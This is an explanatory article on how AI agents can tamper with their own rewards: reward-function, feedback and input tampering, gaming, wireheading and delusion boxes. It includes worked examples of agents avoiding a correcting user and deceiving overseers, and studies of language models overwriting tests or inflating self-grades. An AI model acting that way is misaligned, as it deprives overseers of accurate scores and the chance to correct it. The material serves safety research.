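# Designing AI agents that do not manipulate their own objectives

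## Agents, rewards and utility functions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Chess programs, robot vacuum cleaners and language models that run errands on a computer are all agents. Designers have to express the objective in a form the machine can use, very often a score. A program computes the score, sensors supply it with information, and people may rate the results or correct the program. This scoring system is part of the same world as the task, so a capable agent may be able to raise its score by altering the system instead of doing the task.

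Since about 2011, a small literature has developed on how to build agents that have no incentive to manipulate their own objectives. Safeguards around the scoring program work only until the agent is clever enough to get past them, but an agent with nothing to gain from altering the program doesn't need to be kept out. For this reason, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe their design principles as robust, on this one point, to any increase in the agent's capability. Most of the arguments in this literature concern idealised agents and use a small shared vocabulary.

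### The loop of actions and observations

In the standard model, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) explains for non-specialists, an agent interacts with an environment in a series of time steps. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment and the environment returns an observation. The full record of these exchanges is the history, h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), where a is an action and o is an observation.

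The agent's only information is its history, which it uses to build a world model. The model gives the probability, usually written ρ(o | ha), of each possible next observation o if the agent takes action a after history h. In Hibbard's illustration, the agent is a self-driving car, a is driving down a street, and o is seeing a particular diner on the right. The model uses probabilities because the agent sees only part of its surroundings and cannot predict even that part with certainty.

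A policy is a rule that picks the next action for every possible history. To compare actions, the agent computes the expected value of each one by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results. Suppose a chess player values a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −1, and is choosing between two moves. After the cautious move, the player expects to win with probability 0.3, draw with probability 0.6 and lose with probability 0.1. After the bold move, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

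- Cautious move: 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.2
- Bold move: 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.1

The agent plays the cautious move, even though the bold one wins more often.

Over many steps the same calculation repeats inside itself. Write u(h) for the value the agent assigns to the present moment of a history, and v for total value including the future. Then

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max over a of v(ha)

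v(ha) = sum over o of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

The first line adds the present value to the value of the best next action. The second line averages over how the environment might respond. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later gains count for less. With γ = 0.9, a gain of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81 now. An action that brings no immediate gain can still have the highest value because of what it makes possible later. This can be true of a developing move in chess or of an hour spent rewriting the program that keeps score.

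### Reinforcement learning and its idealised limit

In reinforcement learning, the environment gives the agent a numerical reward at each step, and the agent learns by trial which actions bring the largest total. The designers do not have to explain how to do the task. Hibbard's example is a DeepMind system that learned to play seven Atari video games with no prior model of any of them, only the goal of maximising the score.

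The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. At every step the environment is in some state, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action, and a reward function assigns a reward to each state. The state can describe as little as the position of the dirt in a house or, as Everitt and colleagues allow, as much as the whole physical universe.

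Under partial observation, the agent does not see the state directly. A chess-playing agent with a camera receives an image of the board and has to infer the positions of the pieces from that image and its earlier observations. Two different states can produce the same image, for example if a photograph of the board is covering the lens in one of them.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes model-based agents, which keep an explicit world model and plan with it, from model-free agents, which learn only to estimate the reward to expect from each action in the current situation. The distinction is not sharp, because a model-free agent may implicitly build a model as it learns to make good estimates. It is still important here because some proposed remedies change how the agent scores the futures its model predicts,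 and a designer cannot do that without access to the model. Practitioners have often preferred model-free agents because they avoid the heavy computation that planning requires.

Much of the theory is built on AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Each hypothesis is a computer program that reproduces the observations so far, and its simplicity is measured by the program's length, with each extra bit halving its weight. AIXI is uncomputable because no general procedure can tell which candidate programs will ever finish running, so the search through them never ends.

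AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). Another agent may do better in any single environment. Hibbard remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, since it would start out knowing nothing about roads.

One reason to study an ideal agent that nobody can build is that it isolates the objective from every other source of failure. If an agent with perfect inference and unlimited computation still pursues the wrong thing, more intelligence will not fix the problem. Everitt and Hutter (2018) add that any intelligent agent has a reason to bring its reasoning closer to this ideal, so real systems may approach it as they improve. This is only an expectation, and no theorem guarantees it for a trained neural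 network. Everitt and Hutter also warn against inferring too much about practical agents from results for ideal ones.

Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, which means it cannot represent itself as part of the world. A real agent, however, runs on hardware that its own actions can change, and theorists have had to add that fact to the framework separately.

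### Reward received and utility evaluated

AIXI maximises a reward it receives from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend it to a much wider class of objectives, partly because designers who care about safety may want a modular objective that they can specify and replace themselves. More generally, an objective can be expressed as a utility function, a rule for scoring histories or states of the world that the agent itself evaluates when it chooses actions.

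Formally, reward is one kind of utility. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define a reinforcement-learning agent as one whose utility for a history is the last reward in it. Reinforcement-learning agents and other utility-based agents can therefore calculate expected value in the same way. However, a reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward through its input channel, while other utility-based agents work out utility from their own account of what has happened.

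Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show what this difference does with a chess player that gets reward 1 for winning and −1 for losing. For a moderately intelligent agent the scheme works, and the agent tries to win. A sufficiently intelligent one can see another route to the same reward, which is to modify its sensor so that the sensor always reports a win. Write B(s | a) for the probability, in the agent's estimation, that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) for the probability of observing reward r in that state. The two kinds of agent then rank actions by different sums:

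Reward maximiser: V(a) = sum over s and r of B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

Utility maximiser: V(a) = sum over s of B(s | a) · u(s)

The reward r does not appear in the second sum, so if u depends only on the board, changing the sensor without changing the board cannot raise the total.

The earlier example can include this third option. Suppose meddling with the sensor takes up the player's time and attention, so that its real chances of winning and drawing fall to 0.2 each, and its chance of losing is 0.6. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

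| Action | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious move | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bold move | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alter the sensor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The last two columns agree in the first two rows. Both agents play the same moves as long as they cannot reach the sensor, so an engineer who watched them in ordinary games could not tell which was which. Once they can alter the sensor, they behave completely differently.

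In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would enter a machine that gave them the most pleasant delusions and made them useless to the real world. Everitt and Hutter use this thought experiment to contrast reward maximisers, which would enter the machine, with utility maximisers, which would not.

This would make utility the obvious choice if utility functions were easy to write. Someone has to specify the function in advance, which is manageable for winning positions in chess but very hard for a goal like "make humans happy". The agent must also evaluate the function on its own internal representation of the world, which the designers may be unable to read if the agent uses a neural network. Reward avoids both problems because the people in charge can give it in proportion to how pleased they are with the results, even if they can't say what pleased them.

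Having the agent do its own evaluating is not enough either. One of Ring and Orseau's agents has a goal written into its utility function, but the function depends only on the agent's observations. They argue that this agent too would use a delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent set its own observations. The agent in the chess example is protected because it scores the actual board, but an agent under partial observation has no direct access to the state of its environment.

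### Intended reward, observed reward and instrumental goals

An agent's overseer is the person or system that gives it reward, feedback or corrections. Papers in the field also use the words "user", "principal" and "designer" for this role. In the chess example the overseer might be a judge who looks at the final position and announces the result.

Everitt and Hutter distinguish the reward a judge issues from the reward the agent receives. The judge sees state s and issues a reward, which passes through a function d before reaching the agent. The function depends on the condition of the sensors. Normally d leaves the reward unchanged, but if the agent has modified its sensor, d returns 1 regardless of what the judge issued.

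Everitt and colleagues generalise this into a distinction between the observed reward, which the agent receives, and the intended reward, which it would receive if the score always matched what the designers want done. If the judge is honest, knows the rules and can see the board, the number the judge issues equals the intended reward, and only the sensor can make the observed reward differ from it. If the agent misleads the judge, the number is already wrong before it reaches the sensor, and even a perfect sensor will pass on the error.

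An instrumental goal is something an agent brings about because it leads to more reward or utility. Everitt and colleagues give two conditions for a reward maximiser: the agent can cause the event, and the event increases the agent's observed reward. For a competent chess player, controlling the centre of the board meets both conditions, and so does falsifying a sensor once the player can reach it. Guards and locks aim to remove the first condition, but they become less effective as agents become more capable. The design principles aim to remove the second by arranging the agent's objective so that interference brings no gain.

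A diagram can also help to check whether the definition applies. Everitt and colleagues draw the agent's decisions, events in the world and rewards as points joined by arrows from cause to effect. If no chain of arrows leads from a decision through an event to a reward, the agent cannot have an instrumental goal of influencing that event. Finding such a chain does not prove that the agent has the goal, because an arrow marks only a possible influence. Even a proof that the goal is absent holds only if the diagram leaves out no relevant arrow.

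### Where the question came from

The worry about shortcuts to reward has a precedent in experiments on rats. According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), James Olds was giving a rat brief electrical shocks through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner (1954) published the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. Rats that neglected eating in order to activate such a wire gave the field the word "wireheading", an older and looser name for an agent seizing direct control of its own reward signal. A second line of thought began with Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), which described a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved, by its existing utility function, that the rewrite is useful. Both lines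 were discussed at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. Daniel Dewey argued there that reward maximisers will alter their environments to collect reward without achieving what their designers intended, and proposed agents that learn a utility function instead. At the same conference, Ring and Orseau presented the delusion box and noted that the Gödel machine's proofs would not keep an agent from using it. Hibbard (2012) replied in *Model-based Utility Functions* that agents can avoid self-delusion if their utility depends on a learned model of the environment, though he supported this with two worked examples and acknowledged that he had no proof for a broad class of agents. By 2019 there were several such remedies, and it was often unclear what each one guaranteed or under which assumptions. Everitt and colleagues addressed that problem in a causal analysis, published that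 year and revised in 2021, which identifies the instrumental goals that each design creates and removes.

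## What counts as manipulating an objective

Showing that a design removes the incentive to tamper requires a definition of tampering. Tampering is hard to define because almost everything an agent does affects its score, and most of those effects are ones its designers want.

### Interfering with the reward process

Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as an agent improperly influencing any part of the reward process. That process consists of the scoring program, the sensors that feed it and any channel through which people correct it. They call the program, which may be a learned model, the implemented reward function.

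Reward-function tampering concerns the program itself. Designers assume, often implicitly, that certain conditions will hold, typically that the agent leaves the source code alone and does not interfere with the feedback. They hope that under these conditions the implemented reward function will match the intended one, immediately or eventually. The agent tampers with its reward function when it influences the function by violating one of these conditions. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

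Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so designers often train them on human feedback. This makes feedback tampering possible, a kind of reward-function tampering in which the agent influences the feedback. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to compose one itself. The agent's update replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum, and the update mechanism works normally throughout.

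Input tampering falsifies the information that the reward function receives, without changing the function or its training. A reward function relies on a relationship between its observations and the features of the world that matter for the task. The agent tampers with the input if it changes this relationship "beyond its intended range of variation". Engineers can test a reward function on any string of bits, but they can't test the relationship between the world and the sensors in the same way, because its input is a state of the world.

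### Rocks, diamonds and two switches

Everitt and colleagues' running example is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves from cell to cell. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its intended task is to bring only diamonds into a goal area. In the basic version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

The version for studying tampering stores part of the reward function on the board:

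R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in goal area)

The parameters Θ_diamond and Θ_rock are each either +1 or −1. Each has its own tile, and its value flips when the agent steps there. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, both parameters take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start these values are reversed, so the implemented reward function rewards rocks. The agent is not supposed to walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

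Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all three. The agent's best possible results at each setting are as follows.

| Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | Route to this setting | Best contents of goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | Starting values | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| +1 | −1 | Visit the user | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
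| +1 | +1 | Flip the diamond parameter and avoid the user | Everything | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | Flip the rock parameter and avoid the user | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

A standard reinforcement-learning agent sets both parameters to 1 and collects everything. From the starting values, this takes one step onto the diamond parameter's tile, and the reward gained outweighs the detour in any episode of reasonable length. The agent must then avoid the user, whose correction would cut its reward from 3 to 1 per step. It gets the highest observed reward in the table but a negative intended reward, even though no part of it has malfunctioned. Agents that evaluate the future differently behave differently on the same board, and some gather only the diamond.

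### Why a Markov decision process is not enough

The same board could be a puzzle game with two switches, some objects to push, and a score that depends on the switches and on what is in the goal area. A player who flips the right switch and pushes all the objects into the goal area has solved the puzzle.

The puzzle and the tampering problem are identical when written as a standard Markov decision process. In both, the switch positions are part of the state, the reward is one fixed function of the state, and flipping a switch is an action like any other. Nothing in the formalism marks two of the tiles as the reward function and the rest as ordinary parts of the environment.

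The physics of the board determines neither how to divide the world nor which conditions are intended, so Everitt and colleagues have to specify both by hand. They write Θ*ᴿ for the intended reward function and Θᴿ_t for the implemented one at time t. The observed reward is then R(S_t; Θᴿ_t) and the intended reward is R(S_t; Θ*ᴿ), where S_t is the state. A probability distribution describes how the implemented function changes from one step to the next, as the agent interferes with it or the user corrects it. They represent the intended conditions as a set of permitted state-action pairs.

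Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, makes the same point with a button. A human tester presses the button if an AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on the presses. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it, which clearly looks like an agent seizing its own reward. But suppose the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away. Then the AI is doing exactly what the designers want, even though its software and behaviour are the same.

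So nobody can recognise tampering from an agent's code and conduct alone. The concept is still useful. A program has a bug only relative to what its programmers meant it to do, yet engineers find and fix bugs. But a claim to have prevented tampering depends on an assumption about what people wanted. Armstrong suspects the same is true of attempts to build agents that have little impact on the world or that accept correction.

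### Cases near the boundary

When a robot turns its head, it changes the relationship between the room and the image that reaches its reward function. Everitt and colleagues treat this as ordinary variation, since a robot often has to look around to do its job. But suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no dirt, and it turns to face a clean wall. If the designers meant the head to move freely, the robot has exploited a bad reward function, which penalises only the dirt it can see. If they meant the camera to stay pointed at the floor while the robot is being scored, the same movement is input tampering.

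The definition refers to task-relevant features to cover cases like a photograph taped to a camera lens. The camera still records whatever is in front of it, so the relationship between the full state of the world and the image has not changed. But the relationship between the diamonds and the image has changed, because moving a real diamond no longer alters the image. Everitt and colleagues build this case into a second version of their gridworld, in which the agent sees only four nearby tiles. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and the fake moves with the agent like a photograph stuck to its camera. The reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area, so an agent can get the maximum reward by covering all four visible tiles with fakes and walking to the goal area.

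Another of their examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite-navigation receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The car may not have altered anything. If the receiver always reports the destination at one particular junction, the car only has to go there, and Everitt and colleagues do not count merely visiting states that a flawed reward function overvalues as input tampering. They loosely suggest considering how the reward function's input would change if someone changed the relevant feature a moment earlier. Normally, moving the car a kilometre changes the reported position. If the bug freezes the reading, moving the car makes no difference, so the car has broken the link between its position and the reading by triggering the bug. The answer is less clear for a permanent fault at a junction, because a modeller could treat the fault as part of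 the normal relationship between places and readings.

Persuasion is even harder to classify, because an agent that had no influence on its user's opinion of its work would be of little use. An agent can raise approval by explaining good work clearly or by hiding its mistakes. Under the definition, this influence is tampering only if it breaks an intended condition, such as that the user sees the real results. The definition doesn't specify where honest persuasion ends, so the designers have to decide that when they write the condition. Deceiving the user is feedback tampering if the user's approvals train a reward function, but if the user's judgement is itself the reward function, showing the user false evidence is closer to input tampering.

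### Is "intended range of variation" exact enough?

Armstrong ran into a similar vagueness when he tried to define wireheading. The AI in *Defining AI wireheading* must raise air pressure, which barometers measure. If it takes control of the barometers, or builds a small dome around each one and pumps in air, it is clearly wireheading. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result may be catastrophic, but the pressure really has gone up. Armstrong says an agent wireheads when, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that was meant to measure the goal, and the channel no longer measures it afterwards. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures.

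If the domes expand and merge until a single dome covers the planet, however, the AI has raised the air pressure after all. There is no obvious size at which the wireheading stops, and Armstrong concludes that ambiguous cases must exist. A commenter on the post objects that no reasonably simple utility function would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes. That may well be right about which agents are likely to appear, but it doesn't establish where the boundary is, and a shortage of materials might be enough to produce a medium-sized dome.

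The phrase "intended range of variation" is therefore exact only once somebody has written the range down. This is easy in the gridworld, where any fake diamond or rock falls outside the range. For a household robot, the list would be long and would probably miss something. This vagueness is a bigger problem for measuring tampering than for designing agents that avoid it. A researcher who wants to count how often a trained model tampers has to distinguish permitted from forbidden influence on the reward function, but the distinction is unnecessary for a design that leaves the agent no reason to influence its reward function at all.

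### Gaming, hacking and wireheading

Reward gaming means getting a high reward from a badly specified reward function while leaving the reward process intact. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a boat that should race clockwise around a track and earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The boat can earn as many points by moving back and forth over one arrow. Its sensors are accurate and the program is unaltered, so the remedy is a better scoring rule.

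Leike and colleagues also use the term for an agent that should water tomatoes and is rewarded for the number that look watered. The agent can put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, this is input tampering. It needs a different remedy, because counting watered tomatoes is a good rule if the count is accurate. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler. The agent can't tell the difference from the reward alone.

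Everitt and colleagues are not quite consistent about this boundary. They exclude gaming from reward tampering in their introduction, but later describe input tampering as "a specific variety of gaming" in which false information fools the reward function. Both descriptions make sense, because a function that rewards forged diamonds also gives the wrong reward for some of its inputs. But it is clearer to keep "gaming" for cases in which the agent leaves the reward process alone. Everitt does so in a comment on *Defining AI wireheading*, where he uses "reward hacking" as the general term for observed reward that departs from true performance and divides it into gaming and tampering.

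The two problems also need separate solutions. *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* (DeepMind, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In a discussion of the article, a co-author points out that even a reward function that captured the task perfectly would need protection from tampering once it was running in the world.

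*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines "reward hacking" as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance by the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected true total. This definition compares two reward functions and makes no reference to the reward process, so it covers both the racing boat and the flipped switch.

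Recent papers on language models use "reward hacking" in several ways. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat reward gaming, specification gaming and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. They sort cases by what the model exploits, from surface features such as length to the tests, logs and observation channels of its environment. They put tampering in the environment group. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) equates reward hacking with specification gaming. It separates flawed rewards from loosely constrained environments, though the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment both help specify the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits aimed at a reward or measurement mechanism.

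People also differ on when the term applies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some use it only for what happens during reinforcement learning, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation, even after training. In the training sense, as *Confusion around the term reward hacking* explains, nobody can diagnose it from the model alone, because the diagnosis also requires the reward function that trained the model and the true reward.

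A paper on reward hacking may or may not be about tampering. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the model has permission to write to its own evaluation environment and can corrupt the evaluator so that it returns high scores for any solution, which is reward-function tampering in the strict sense. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the model has to summarise an article whose file is empty, and a checker looks only at the format of the answer. A model that invents a summary has gamed the checker without altering it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) draws the same distinction between models that overwrite unit tests or patch the scoring code and models whose answers exploit a checker's assumptions about what is correct.

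These differences affect how to read published rates. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling different mechanisms into one figure, and asks researchers to report whether the model could inspect the scoring code and what rule they used to identify exploits. Such a rule serves the same purpose as Everitt and colleagues' intended conditions. The rates can differ greatly. The models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested often gamed their specifications, whereas the tampering covered in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) was rare and followed an artificial course of training.

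The term "wireheading" is no more precise. Everitt and colleagues apply it to interference with the reward program or its output. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, applies it to the delusion box, which falsifies observations. He reasons that the agent using the box, like the rat pressing the bar, increases the reward it receives. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* lists specification gaming and input tampering among the things people call wireheading.

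### Causal influence diagrams

The test for instrumental goals that uses chains of arrows can be stated exactly with a causal influence diagram, a graph without cycles that has three kinds of node. Square nodes are the agent's decisions. Diamond nodes are utilities, whose expected sum the agent maximises. In reinforcement learning, these are the rewards. Round nodes, called chance nodes, represent everything else. A solid arrow into a chance or utility node marks a possible causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value at the other end when it decides.

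Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that recommends posts and aims for clicks. The choice of post affects the user's opinions, and both the post and the opinions affect the clicks:

post → opinion → clicks

post → clicks

Suppose a mild post leaves the user relaxed and a heated one leaves the user agitated, with these invented probabilities of a click:

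| | Relaxed user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Mild post | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Heated post | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The system's best choice is the heated post, which agitates the user and gets a click with probability 0.7, compared with 0.4 for the mild post. We can test whether the agitation makes a click more likely by supposing that the user sees the heated post but has the mood that the mild post would have produced. The probability of a click then falls to 0.3, so the agitation helps the system get clicks.

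The formal definition is based on this substitution. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, changing X alone to the value it would have had under some other decision would change expected utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from the decision through X to a utility node. The path is necessary because without it, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, and in both cases the substitution leaves expected utility unchanged.

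A diagram that admits an incentive shows only that some set of probabilities fitting the diagram would create it. The probabilities in the actual system may not, so a diagram can rule an incentive out but never prove one present. Suppose a heated post gets a click with probability 0.7 and a mild one with probability 0.4, whatever the user's mood. The arrows can stay as they are, but changing the mood alone no longer affects clicks, so there is no incentive to influence it. The system still chooses the heated post, which agitates the user as a side effect, so removing an incentive to influence something does not guarantee that the agent will stop influencing it.

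Designers can use the rule to find an arrow to remove. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the reward, but the recommender still has an incentive to choose posts the user would like. This works only if the model predicts clicks based on the user's original opinions, without the effects of earlier posts.

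Everitt and colleagues add that if every path from a variable to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else. For example, an agent might clean a dirty gauge.

The method cannot compare the strengths of two incentives, works poorly when causal relationships change over time, and requires the modeller to know the causal structure. This last requirement is easier to meet when designing agents, because many of the arrows in the diagram follow from the designers' own choices. The theorem also covers only a single decision, although a modeller can often reduce a longer problem to that form by fixing the policy for later decisions or by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision.

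In the gridworld with the two switches, the agent's first action A₁ can reach the next reward R₂ by two routes:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂

The designers want the agent to use the upper route, which runs through the state of the board, where the agent moves rocks and diamonds. The lower route runs through the implemented reward function. A standard agent has an instrumental goal to tamper on this board because flipping the diamond parameter raises the best observed reward from 2 to 3 per step, as the table shows. If the implemented reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the lower route would still exist, but the agent would gain nothing by using it.

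## The argument that a capable reward maximiser will tamper

On the board with two switches, a standard agent tampers because one extra step raises its reward for the rest of the episode. Several researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable agent will tamper in almost any environment. According to Hibbard, Hutter wrote in 2005 that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from people, might manipulate or threaten them to raise that reward. Hibbard proposed in 2001 that AI systems learn to recognise happiness in human faces and voices and use it as reinforcement. He later conceded that such a system might alter people so that they express happiness more often.

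### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent takes the actions with the highest expected observed reward.
2. It can learn that some available action controls the reward signal.
3. That action yields more observed reward than the task does.
4. No cost of the action, such as effort or later punishment, outweighs the gain.

The conclusion that the agent will tamper follows almost immediately, so any disagreement has to be about the premises. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a version of it for rewards between 0 and 1. They assume that a tampering action is available in every state and always yields an expected reward of 1, while task actions yield at most r_task, which is less than 1. An agent that tampers at every step then has a total discounted reward of

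1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

If the agent takes a task action first and tampers at every later step, its total is at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). This is at least 1 − r_task lower than the 1/(1 − γ) it gets by tampering from the start. With γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.7, the totals are 9.7 and 10, so even one task action before tampering lowers the agent's total by 0.3.

This proof assumes the fourth premise, because in it nobody ever repairs the signal or switches the agent off. Suppose instead that overseers catch a tampering agent with probability q at each step, and that it gets no reward after that. With γ = 0.9, constant tampering is worth 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − q)), and constant honest work at 0.7 per step is worth 7. If q is 0.1, tampering is worth only about 5.3, so the agent does the task. The two options are worth the same when q is just under 5%, so good enough security can defeat the argument.

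The premises are not necessary for tampering either, because a trained agent may take a shortcut that a perfect maximiser would reject. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) could reset their own internal signal, which was modelled on bodily needs. They relieved their needs and ended their episodes without solving the task, although solving it was the optimal policy in every setting the researchers checked. When resetting the signal carried a modest penalty, the agents solved the task again.

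A reward maximiser that tampers may still do its task. Africa and Ting trained two small language models to answer questions and grade their own answers, with the grade as the reward. Llama-3.1-8B mostly abandoned its tasks. Mistral-7B inflated its grades but still got about three-quarters of its arithmetic right, since a correct answer did not prevent it from giving itself a high grade.

### The delusion box

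Ring and Orseau divide the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, where the task is, and a delusion box, which stands between the inner environment and the agent. Every action has two parts:

a_t = (d_t, aᵉ_t)

The first part of each action, d_t, is a program for the box to run. The second, aᵉ_t, is what the agent does in the inner environment. When the inner environment produces an observation oᵉ_t, the agent receives d_t(oᵉ_t) instead. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, so it has to discover the box by exploring.

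Since a reinforcement-learning agent's reward is part of its observation, it can send the box a program that replaces the reward with 1 and leaves the rest alone. Whether this is worthwhile depends on P, the agent's probability that the box exists, and on r, the average reward it expects from honest work if it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau compare a low estimate of the value of using the box with a high estimate of the value of not using it:

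Using the box: more than P × 1

Not using it: less than P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The first estimate counts no reward at all from worlds without a box. The second assumes that honest work earns the maximum in those worlds. The agent uses the box, at the latest, once the first exceeds the second:

P > 1 − P(1 − r)

P(2 − r) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that is already doing well has less to gain, so it needs to be surer that the box is there. With r = 1 it has nothing to gain, and the threshold is 1.

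Both estimates are biased against using the box, so the formula gives a sufficient condition, and the agent may well start using the box at a lower probability. Suppose honest work earns r whether or not the box exists, and sending a program to the box wastes the step if it doesn't. Using the box is then worth P and honest work is worth r, so the threshold for r = 0.5 falls from 0.67 to 0.5. If sending the program loses the agent no reward, any probability above zero is enough.

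Once the box is set, every action in the inner environment brings the same reward, so the objective no longer favours the task over anything else the agent might do. Ring and Orseau's formal definition breaks ties lexicographically, so the agent's behaviour would depend on how its actions were labelled.

Ring and Orseau call this behaviour undesirable because the agent stops maximising its utility with respect to the true environment. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) objects that the agent has found more reward in a formally valid way, and that the "true" environment may be something it does not find rewarding. The objection is right, but it does not weaken the argument that a capable agent will tamper. Ring and Orseau also say that, from its own perspective, the agent is just doing its job. The agent need not hold a false belief, since it can alter its reward and still receive accurate information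 about everything else.

### Four kinds of agent

Ring and Orseau give the same box to three other agents, which differ from the first in what they value and how they weight the future.

| Agent | Source of utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, once | Shows itself those observations |
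| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids constant use |

Each step of delay halves the value that the goal-seeking agent places on reaching its goal. If the shortest satisfying sequence of observations has length m and honest work takes n actions, the agent will use the box if P exceeds 2^(m − n), and may use it at lower values. With m = 2 and n = 5, this threshold is 2^(−3), or 0.125. When a task is long, the agent can therefore prefer the box even if it doubts that the box exists.

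A prediction-seeking agent loses utility each time it makes a prediction error. It makes fewer errors learning that its world contains a box than learning exactly which world it is in, because the class of worlds with a box has a higher prior probability than any one member. Once the agent believes in the box, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence and makes no further errors. Unlike the reinforcement-learning agent, the prediction-seeking and goal-seeking agents have to blind themselves to benefit from the box.

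The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite preference, because constant use of the box would stop it from gaining knowledge. Its utility for a history h is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all environments consistent with that history, so it gains by ruling environments out. The agent wrote the box's program, so it can learn nothing from the output about the inner environment behind the box. It has to look at the unaltered observations to rule out any of the possible inner environments.

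Ring and Orseau show that a knowledge-seeking agent has no motive to deceive itself, but their conclusion that it may be the most suitable kind for artificial general intelligence seems too generous. An agent that wants only to learn about its surroundings has no particular reason to do what people ask, and some informative experiments would be very destructive.

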